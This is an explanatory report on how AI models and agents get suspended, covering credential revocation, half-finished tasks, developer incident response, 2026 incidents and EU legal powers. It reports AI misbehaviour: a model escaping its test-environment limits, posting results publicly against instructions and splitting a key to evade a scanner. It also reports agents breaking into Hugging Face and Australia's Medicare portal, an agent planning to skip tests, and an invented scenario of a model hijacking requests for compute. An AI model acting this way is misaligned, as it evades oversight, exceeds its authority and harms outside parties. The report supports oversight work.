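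In Zhu and Wang's solution, the operator withdraws the agent's authority at its source, and every outside service then blocks any action that depends on that authority. In a few tests on a prototype, an already scheduled action still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority, but the full method stopped it. The system can also report that it is unclear whether the agent has stopped, and it never counts a missing reply from a service as success. A company that reports a completed suspension to a regulator ought to be able to distinguish a confirmed stop from an unconfirmed one.

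Agents often create helper agents to share the work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one agent's authority should cancel every credential derived from it, directly or indirectly. Zhu and Wang think this is too crude when agents share helpers. If the bookkeeper's agent and a colleague's agent use the same helper, cancelling the helper's access also stops the colleague's work. Leaving its access alone might let it finish the suspicious payment on the colleague's authority. Zhu and Wang would let the helper continue only with work that the colleague's permission covers by itself.

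To stop a single agent, an operator has to be able to tell it apart from the others. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose an identifier for each instance of an agent, meaning one running copy that serves one user. The identifier would connect an agent to the helpers it creates and follow it from one service to the next. Existing access keys can't do this because each is valid for a single service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends an identifier for every instance, along with a log of everything that instance does. Without identifiers, a bank that sees a suspicious payment from one of a thousand identical agents may have to block them all.

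Chan and colleagues also suggest separate access channels for agents. If malicious text were spreading from agent to agent, for example, a shop or bank could close the agents' channel and continue to serve people. Identifiers and separate channels both depend on wide adoption. Thieves can steal identifiers, and an agent that can use a website as a person does may use the channel meant for people.

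*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that an operator can withdraw its powers without losing its records. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a compromised agent whose access has only been revoked may still be registered and trusted elsewhere, and favors removing it completely. Removal makes sense once the operator knows that an attacker controls the agent. Before then, the better first step is to freeze the agent and prevent it from obtaining new keys, because removal would destroy the identity of an agent that may have done nothing wrong.

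### The danger of stopping halfway

A fast stop can itself do damage. Perez compares agents to chemical plants, where cutting the power during a reaction can cause the leak that operators wanted to prevent, so plants shut down in a set order.

Suppose the company cuts off the bookkeeper's agent while it is paying forty suppliers. The bank has sent the eighteenth payment, but the agent has not yet recorded it. When someone restarts the agent the next day, it pays the eighteenth supplier again. Khan found this kind of fault in the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, a popular framework. After a pause, LangGraph reran the interrupted step from the beginning and repeated any action the step had already taken. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and did not repeat it.

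If an agent is stopped while moving customer records from an old database to a new one, some customers will be in one and some in the other. Staff who search only the new database will conclude that the rest don't exist. If the agent was deleting old records as it went, returning to the old database won't solve the problem, because the customers already moved will be missing from it.

Developers can prevent much of the harm from stopping an agent mid-task by having it work in small batches, record each completed batch, and stop only between batches. A unique reference on each payment lets the bank reject duplicates. An operator who has a few minutes can refuse new tasks, let the current batch finish, cancel the queued jobs and then revoke the agent's keys. If the agent is emptying a bank account, the operator should cut off its access to the account first and repair the records later.

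Neither of the new stopping methods repairs half-finished work. Khan's gate doesn't handle transactions that take several steps, and Zhu and Wang's system can confirm that an agent will take no further action, but not that its work is complete. Chan and colleagues propose adding ways to reverse what agents do, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. Sellers may resist this because they could no longer count on a sale being final. Reversals also can't undo physical injuries, and making them easy might make developers and users less careful.

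### What a developer cannot switch off

Almost none of these measures work on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The maker has no account to close, and whoever runs a copy can leave out the classifiers. The maker can only stop offering the file and shut down its own hosted version. Maldonado concludes that any required safety testing of open-weight models has to come before publication.

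Companies other than the developer still have some control over an open-weight model. A cloud provider can refuse to run it, and a website that distributes models can remove it, although Perez found no law in his survey that covers such websites. Banks, email providers and online shops can block a harmful agent's accounts whatever model it uses. Chan and colleagues add that no company monitors a model running on someone's own computer, so reports from the people and companies that deal with agents using such models may be the only way to learn about them. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their permission to run. These chips could stop open-weight models too, but whoever renews the permission would also have power over everything else that people run on them.

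When several clouds offer the same model, even its developer may not be able to act on all of them at once. Anthropic began releasing a fix for one of its 2025 faults on 4 September. By 16 September the fix had reached Anthropic's own platforms and Google's, but it was still being rolled out to Amazon's when the company published its account. Closing access to a model is simpler than repairing it and should take much less time, but a classifier update has to go through a process similar to a repair. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026, its own products received the new version first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Until every service has the update, a person whose request is blocked on one can try another. The developer can prevent this only by suspending the model on the slower clouds until the update arrives.

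In practice, a developer is limited in how far it can restrict or shut down a system when customers have no fallback. O'Brien and colleagues would have developers arrange a substitute in advance, either a less capable system or human staff, but the substitute is only useful if the same stop doesn't disable it. A hospital whose backup is another model from the same developer would lose both if a regulator suspended all of that developer's models.

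When a model is suspended, some users move to another, possibly one that no US authority can patch or switch off, as Maldonado warns. She also expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers, which protects them from a mistaken suspension but can also defeat a justified one. If a customer's software switches automatically to a second supplier when the first goes offline, a hijacked agent will continue on the new model with the same passwords. Cutting off an agent's tools is therefore a more reliable way to stop it than withdrawing the model.

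## How developers and platforms stop systems on their own decision

A company that runs an AI system can switch it off without asking a court or a regulator. In Perez's count, companies stopped systems slightly more often than agencies and courts combined. Most of these companies employ software engineers, who learned to stop systems on little evidence long before AI agents existed.

### Contain first, explain later

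*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's handbook on keeping large online services running, warns engineers against looking for the root cause of a major outage before they have the service working as well as it can under the circumstances. An engineer might send traffic away from a failing data center, or go back to an earlier version of the software, and read the logs once customers can work again. The handbook adds that engineers should save the logs before changing anything.

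Security teams have a similar habit, with more exceptions. Current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), separates containment, which keeps an incident from spreading, from the later work of removing its cause and restoring normal service. Containment can be automatic, and an organisation can authorise its internet or cloud provider in advance to act on its behalf. Teams have to weigh quick recovery against watching the attacker for longer or investigating more thoroughly, so the guidance doesn't tell them always to stop first. Some teams lure an intruder into an isolated copy of the system to study them. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous, because the intruder may use it to get into other machines.

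Two of their recommendations bear directly on provisional suspension. The first is to sort containment measures by how long they should last, such as an emergency workaround that someone must remove within hours or a temporary one with a two-week limit. The second is to give outsiders a way to report that an organisation's systems are attacking theirs, and to take such reports seriously. Staff then do a preliminary review to confirm that an incident has happened and judge its urgency, which is a much smaller task than finding out who or what caused it.

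Stopping first works well in this setting because the firm runs the machine, can read its logs and pays for the outage. Its engineers often find out within hours whether the alarm was false, and they can usually restore the machine. The firm also loses money if it leaves a compromised server running, so it has reason to avoid both needless shutdowns and late ones.

An AI developer can read its own logs too, at least for models it hosts, while a victim outside the company sees only what the agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains what investigators need after an agent misbehaves, including a record of the tools it used and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before acting. In one experiment the paper covers, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests it was supposed to pass.

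However, the developer isn't always harmed by leaving a system running. The developer suffers when a faulty model annoys paying customers, but if the developer's agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the stranger suffers, and the developer may lose more by stopping the system than by leaving it running.

### A plan for AI developers

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues adapted the security industry's methods to AI. They drew on NIST's 2012 guide, which the guide by Nelson and colleagues later replaced, and divided the work into four stages.

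**Preparation** includes working out what could go wrong and setting a threshold for acting. For biological weapons, the threshold might be evidence that someone had used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer's plan would then be to hold an emergency meeting, restrict the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation. **Monitoring** combines regular tests of the released model with user reports, news coverage and incident databases. Staff sort the resulting alerts into real incidents, harmless events such as an authorised security test, and false alarms.

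During **execution**, the company warns governments and other developers, judges how severe the incident is, and contains it before trying to fix the underlying fault. In **recovery**, it tests the repair, preferably with outside auditors, and tells customers what happened. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. One option is to keep such a model off the market until independent reviewers approve its return.

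One recommendation is to put a single team in charge, such as a security operations center that watches a company's systems day and night. Each company would decide who has the authority to stop a model. It could let software act by itself where people would be too slow, or spread the authority widely. Toyota let any worker on its production line pull a cord to halt it, and Amazon lets customer-support staff withdraw a product after complaints about defects.

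In one of their invented scenarios, a model begins giving many users answers unrelated to their questions between one and two in the morning. An automatic limit on bad answers shuts out everyone except a small group of essential customers, who keep getting the strange answers. By five the security team has concluded that someone is hacking the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down. Only afterwards does the team discover that the model itself had been hijacking other people's requests to get more computing power for a task.

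In practice, a team leader or company might hesitate to stop a system. The company may fear falling behind less careful competitors, and O'Brien and colleagues also name damage to its reputation and claims for breach of contract. Withdrawing a model may achieve little if an open-weight model will soon match it. Competition also tempts companies to play down risks before release, which leaves more risks for an emergency stop to address.

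O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to withdraw AI models as more businesses build on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and in 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing that invented facts, after three days, so few people could have come to depend on either. For models that people do depend on, O'Brien and colleagues suggest contracts that let the developer withdraw the service and that make exceptions to its uptime promises, so that customers can't press it to restore a dangerous model. Developers could also share the losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do, and governments could penalise companies that fail to withdraw dangerous models promptly.

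False alarms are a problem even inside the company, because staff who see too many start to ignore alarms. O'Brien and colleagues would use a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

### What companies have promised since

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable models. A developer that signs it commits to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its risks become unacceptable, but the developer initially makes that judgment itself. The code sets fixed deadlines for reporting. After learning that its model may be involved in a serious incident, a developer has two days to report a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious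 cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. These reports go to the authorities, so victims may not hear as quickly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused.

Companies' own safety frameworks mostly deal with whether to train or release a model, and companies can change the promises in them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's means of controlling it. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a developer that paused alone might not make the world safer if others carried on. O'Brien and colleagues had described the same worry about competitors.

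OpenAI kept a promise to halt work on a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it had adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 the company announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new rule for OpenAI's staff. Automated monitors watch the training and testing of the company's stronger models whenever those models use tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are supposed to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

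Pausing a system whenever nobody can clear an alarm within half an hour is a very strict version of stopping first, because people who want to continue have to disprove the alarm. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it watches. The company can accept frequent mistaken pauses because most of them only delay its own research. If a hospital's agent followed the same rule, the delays would harm patients.

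### How long the stops lasted

The time a company needs to stop a system differs a great deal from the time it needs to bring it back.

| What stopped | How quickly | How long until it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini: images of people, February 2024 | Within days of public complaints | About six months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Rollback began three days after full release | The older version was back for everyone about 24 hours later |
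| OpenAI: training of its latest models by trial and error, summer 2026 | In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, but longer for some projects |

Google paused the Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people but left other kinds of image available. Gemini had been showing historical figures, such as Nazi-era German soldiers, as people of varied ethnicity, and it had refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. A day after the pause, Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not allowed for prompts where a range made no sense. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, said he hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks. Knowing the cause was not enough to make the feature reliable, and it did not begin to return until late August, with a new image model and at first only for paying subscribers using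 English.

GPT-4o was much easier to withdraw because OpenAI still had the old version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company could return them all to a model they already knew. OpenAI worked out most of the causes after the rollback and published a longer explanation on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first explanation thin, compared this one to a good postmortem of an outage.

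Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests measured flattery, and the users' approval was weak evidence against the testers' doubts because people who are being flattered are poor judges of whether a model flatters them. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to let such doubts block future releases, even when test results look good.

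In 2026 OpenAI paused a model that only its own staff were using. The model could work by itself for very long periods and kept trying when it met an obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model spent an hour finding a way around the limits on its test environment, then posted results on a public website, although staff had told it to post them only in the company's internal chat. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login key, so the model split the key into pieces and reassembled it where the scanner wouldn't detect it.

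OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, wrote new tests based on these failures and retrained it. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When the company replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and has kept adjusting the monitor, because the cautious first version interrupted people too often. The company has given no dates for the pause or the return, so outsiders cannot tell how long the model kept running after the first incident.

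Stopping the model did not undo the effects of its work. It had posted a faster method of training a small language model to a public contest. Staff quickly withdrew the results, but other competitors had already seen them, and six successive record-holding entries used the method.

OpenAI imposed a broader pause after agents from its tests broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped using its most capable models in research work where they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run again in a restricted, more secure way, then reviewed the paused projects one by one to decide which could resume. When OpenAI described this on 18 August, much of the work on Astra was still waiting for stronger security, and its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI could pause so much work partly because the work was internal and nobody outside the company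 lost a service.

### Stopping what someone else hosts or publishes

In December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images, included links to child sexual abuse material. Developers had used the list to train image generators. LAION, the German non-profit that had compiled the list, withdrew it as the report came out, saying it wanted to be sure the data was safe before publishing it again. It worked with child-protection organisations to match the links against lists of known abuse images, removed 2,236 links, and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, at the end of August 2024.

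That took eight months, but waiting did far less damage than it would have for a working service. Researchers could use other data, and leaving the links up would have helped people find criminal images. The withdrawal did not change models already trained on the list, and LAION could only ask people with downloaded copies to switch to the new version.

In January 2025, Edwin Rijgersberg deleted the files of GEITje, his open-weight Dutch language model, from Hugging Face at the urgent request of BREIN, a foundation that enforces copyright for Dutch publishers and other rights holders. BREIN objected that the model's training data included pirated books. No court had decided whether training on those books was unlawful. The model did not return, and no later review was going to restore it, because BREIN had demanded removal rather than a pause.

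In both cases the maker removed the work and the hosting site did not have to overrule anyone, so the cases are direct evidence about pressure on publishers but only indirect evidence about platforms. A lone developer sued over a free model can lose a lot by keeping it online and gains little by winning. A large company that earns billions from a model has the opposite incentive. Leaving the decision to them can therefore lead the lone developer to suspend a harmless model and the large company to keep a harmful one running.

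Hosts could do more than they usually do. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI runs in data centers belonging to a few cloud companies, which know who is renting their machines. These companies could therefore refuse to run a harmful open-weight model and also help identify who is behind it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a direct line between law enforcement and cloud providers, and an emergency plan, agreed with developers in advance, that sets out who does what. Without such a plan, a host that receives an alarming report about a customer's model has to judge it without the developer's logs, and might ignore it or pull the service to be safe.

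### When nobody stopped in time

The strongest evidence against leaving decisions to stop AI systems entirely to developers comes from 2026, when OpenAI's agents caused trouble on other people's systems and the company was late to learn of it or to talk about it.

A company can't decide to stop an agent if it doesn't know that the agent is misbehaving. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried on for days. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and alerted the FBI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said afterwards it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the "highest risk" work. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the magazine that watching agents' logs was basic.

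Earlier in the year, a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-used German wiki for software developers. On 4 September, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. On 5 September, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. Nolan (2026) writes that the company confirmed the episode only after a Reuters report in which unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. They may have learned of it only after the Hugging Face break-in, so it isn't clear that acting sooner on the wiki would have prevented the break-in.

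The breach of an Australian government website took longest to come to light. Emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November allow a fairly exact timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme |
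| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible, Services Australia |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of it |

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The government later revealed that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

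No suspension is known to have resulted specifically from the Medicare breach. OpenAI's August account of its pauses gives two reasons for them, the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability. It leaves out the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's security team had recorded six days earlier. Some of the pauses may well have covered agents of the same kind, but they came too late to prevent the breach, which happened in June.

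OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach, because its monitoring had missed it at the time and staff had to search the records of billions of runs. The company then took another four weeks to email the government. That second delay is harder to excuse, since OpenAI asked for nothing in the email and already knew which agency to warn. If the EU code's limit for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied, OpenAI would probably have had to report to the authorities within five days.

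The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where the message sat unread for about a day and a half. The message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His government's handling fell short of the careful monitoring of outside reports that Nelson and colleagues recommend.

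OpenAI's incentives explain much of the difference between these cases and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's flattering answers embarrassed the company in front of its customers for as long as they continued, and it lost little by going back to the old model. The wiki's owners and Services Australia were not customers who could leave, and OpenAI could expect only bad publicity and regulators' attention from disclosure. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* adds that a company spending so heavily in a concentrated market has strong reasons to keep releasing products, which makes it hard to persuade its own staff to accept a voluntary slowdown.

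OpenAI did slow down, which counts against the most cynical reading. It held back its largest training run at considerable cost. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, thought the new measures were probably enough for the current generation of agents if OpenAI carried them out well. But OpenAI acted after the attack on Hugging Face had become public and the FBI was involved. In June, Anthropic had come under similar pressure over Fable 5 and declined to pause the model because it believed the report was trivial. Anthropic may have been right, but it was judging a complaint against its own product.

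Voluntary stopping therefore seems adequate for faults that a company can see and that hurt its own customers, but much less adequate for harm to outsiders. The Australian government drew a similar lesson from the Medicare breach and set up a taskforce and a rapid review. It now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it hopes to introduce in 2027.

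## Legal powers to order a stop before a final ruling

A European regulator that wanted to stop a chatbot within days would probably do better to use the EU's 2016 privacy law than its 2024 AI Act. Under the AI Act, regulators normally have to evaluate a system and let the company correct it before they can restrict it. Authorities can act faster under laws on personal data, online platforms and exports, and courts can do so by issuing temporary orders before they decide a case.

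Legislators wrote those laws for other purposes, so each covers only some harms. For example, a data protection authority can act against a chatbot that leaks payment details, but not against one that explains how to break into a power station.

### AI systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes AI systems, the products people use, from general-purpose models, which can sit underneath many products. The main power over systems is in the EU AI Act's *Article 79*. It belongs to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale are safe and legal. An authority opens a case when it has sufficient reason to think that a system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The case can then go through five steps:

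1. The authority evaluates the system against the Act's requirements. Article 79 sets no deadline for this.
2. If it finds a breach, it orders the operator (the company that makes, sells or uses the system) to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator gets at most 15 working days.
3. If the operator doesn't do enough in that time, the authority must take provisional measures. It can ban or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
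4. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states, and includes the operator's arguments and the duration of the measures.
5. The Commission and the other states have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere in the EU have to restrict the system too.

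If someone objects, the Commission decides the matter under Article 81 of the EU AI Act. It consults the authority and the operator, and has six months from the original notice to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. Either every member state then restricts the system, or the first state has to lift its measure.

Suppose a call centre in Lyon uses software that infers from workers' voices whether they are angry. The EU AI Act prohibits this except for medical or safety reasons. The French authority evaluates the software, the maker refuses to withdraw it, and the authority bans it and notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027. Other states can object until 31 March, and the Commission has until 30 April to decide whether the ban is justified. Meanwhile, the software is illegal to sell in France, but a Spanish call centre may still be able to buy it.

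An authority can impose these provisional measures only after it has found a breach and waited for a correction. They are provisional because other governments can still object. If none does, the national restriction extends across the EU. The operator can't lodge an objection under Article 79, but it can go to its national courts. The EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation also gives the operator at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent. In urgent cases, the authority must hear the operator as soon as possible after acting and then reconsider the measure.

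The same regulation requires authorities to have a product withdrawn if it poses a serious risk that cannot be removed any other way, and it sets no correction period. It also covers AI systems, so an authority that saw an immediate danger to life might be able to act faster than Article 79 suggests, though it would still have to assess the risk first.

The AI Act requires faster action when companies test high-risk systems on the public before release. Under Article 60, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company whose test leads to a serious incident must immediately reduce the danger, or suspend the test until it has, without waiting for an authority's evaluation. The difference is reasonable because few people depend on a test.

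### Who can complain, and about what

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved many Article 79 cases to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office now has sole charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and, with some exceptions, of systems whose maker also built the underlying model. Article 75a of the EU AI Act gives the office the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems.

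If the bookkeeper whose assistant made the £6,000 payment worked in Lyon, she would complain to the AI Office, because the company behind the assistant built its own model. She would have to give her name and contact details, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Businesses that build on another company's model can complain about that company through a separate channel, but must also identify themselves. PPC Land expects this to deter some of them, because they would be accusing a supplier they depend on and the supplier could see the file. Only people with a professional connection to an AI provider, such as its employees, can report anonymously.

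Her complaint would probably fail. The Act's demanding requirements apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and paying invoices isn't one of them. The assistant's main obligation is to make clear that it is an AI. If it does that, the office has no breach to correct, even if the assistant pays strangers. A £6,000 loss is also hard to describe as a threat to health, safety or fundamental rights.

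For now, authorities mostly cannot use Article 79 even against systems on the high-risk list. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but according to a client alert by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Omnibus postponed the main high-risk requirements. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, authorities can use Article 79 mainly against prohibited practices and companies that hide the fact that people are dealing with AI. No authority is known to have used it to stop a system yet.

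### General-purpose models

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on the same day in August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, expanding oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. An alert is the Act's closest equivalent to an official harm report about a model. It allows the AI Office to investigate but doesn't restrict anything by itself.

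*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the EU AI Office can use in turn. The office can demand documents, then evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary, and finally request measures under Article 93, which include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

Under *Article 93*, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" before the European Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk. A withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate", so on paper the Commission could ask a company to withdraw a model without evaluating it. In practice a company would challenge such a request, and it has the same right to be heard as the operator of a system.

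The Commission would still depend on the company to switch the model off. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company might avoid a withdrawal by promising safeguards, which the Commission can make legally binding before it closes the case. The US government similarly ended the dispute over Fable 5 by accepting undertakings from Anthropic.

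Article 93 is of little use against a model that its maker has never released, because there is nothing to withdraw from the market. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI, so a European regulator with the same problem would have needed another power or OpenAI's cooperation.

The Commission's draft procedural rules of March 2026 would let it order interim measures against a model on a preliminary finding of infringement, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The measures could include keeping the model off the market. The Commission could act before opening formal proceedings, but it would have to show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or some other public interest.

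Nothing suggests that the AI Office is eager to use such powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where those fail. The AI Office is not known to have asked any company to withdraw a model. Christoph thinks it has far too few people, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising these models by 2030. An understaffed office will find it hard to check an alarming report over a weekend, and may be tempted to wait or accept the company's account.

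### Interim measures against ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the EU put ChatGPT on its list of very large online services, the first AI chatbot there, according to CNA's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives listed services extra duties to assess and reduce risks. OpenAI has four months to prepare, so these duties begin around the end of December.

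Listing also makes OpenAI subject to Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission order interim measures once it has opened proceedings against a listed service. The Commission must have prima facie evidence of a breach, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to the service's users. An order lasts for a set period, which the Commission can renew, and the company can challenge it in the EU's courts. Under Article 76, a company that disobeys an order can owe up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it does so.

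The DSA does not list interim measures among the decisions that require the Commission to hear the company first. The Commission asked for a response anyway when it first threatened to order them under Article 70, in April 2024. TikTok had launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission suspected that the app could be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand. On 22 April it announced that it intended to suspend the rewards throughout the EU and gave TikTok two days to reply. TikTok suspended them itself on the second day. In August the Commission made TikTok's promise not to bring them back legally binding, without ruling on whether the app was addictive.

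The Commission could do the same to a ChatGPT feature once OpenAI's new duties apply. If OpenAI released another update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users, without properly assessing the risk to vulnerable users, that failure could count as the breach, and the users' distress could make the case urgent. The Commission could then order a stop to the update without stopping the rest of ChatGPT.

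Article 70 would be less useful against an agent that harms outsiders. It requires a risk to the service's own users, and Hugging Face's staff were not harmed as users of ChatGPT. The law again covers harm to users, which companies already have some reason to stop.

### Data protection orders in Italy and South Korea

European data protection authorities have used Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows them to limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot has to process what its users type, so such a limit can amount to a shutdown.

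On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details to other people. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It issued the order before hearing from OpenAI or finishing an investigation. The Garante's president signed it alone as an urgent measure, subject to confirmation by the full board, and OpenAI had 20 days to respond.

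The order covered the data of people in Italy. OpenAI complied by blocking ChatGPT throughout the country, much as Anthropic later shut out all users to comply with an order about foreigners.

On 11 April, after talks with OpenAI, the Garante published a list of changes the company had to make, most of them by 30 April. The US government did not do this for Anthropic. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it and ask users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline, although some of the harder work, including a proper age check, was due later. The Garante lifted the stop because of partial repairs and a timetable for the rest, before it had decided whether OpenAI had broken the law.

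The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a court annulled the fine in March 2026, nearly three years after the original emergency order. If the Garante had kept ChatGPT offline until the dispute was over, Italians would have gone without it all that time because of a case the authority eventually lost. The annulment doesn't show that the emergency order was a mistake, since a fine and a four-week stop need different justifications.

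Italy could not issue that order as easily today. In 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. It has since moved its European service to an Irish company, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead authority. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, other authorities can still take urgent measures in their own countries, but only in exceptional circumstances and for no more than three months.

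In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court for an urgent order to make X, the social network, stop using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, and the case ended in September when X made the commitment permanent. The court never ruled on whether the training was lawful.

Italy used its older method in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had suddenly become popular. The Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, two days after asking, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately and opened an investigation. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before. An authority has much less reason to wait for a hearing when a company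 has no local office and does not intend to answer.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission questioned DeepSeek and found problems in how it handled data. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. It followed the commission's recommendation and suspended new downloads of its app from 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use DeepSeek in a web browser.

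In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. One of the Chinese companies had received the text that people typed into the chatbot. Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they stopped. The Korean measure was less restrictive than Italy's order against ChatGPT, but it also protected people less, because everyone who had already installed the app went on sending data to DeepSeek during those ten weeks. These existing users were the only people whose data was certainly at risk.

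### Export controls and courts in the United States

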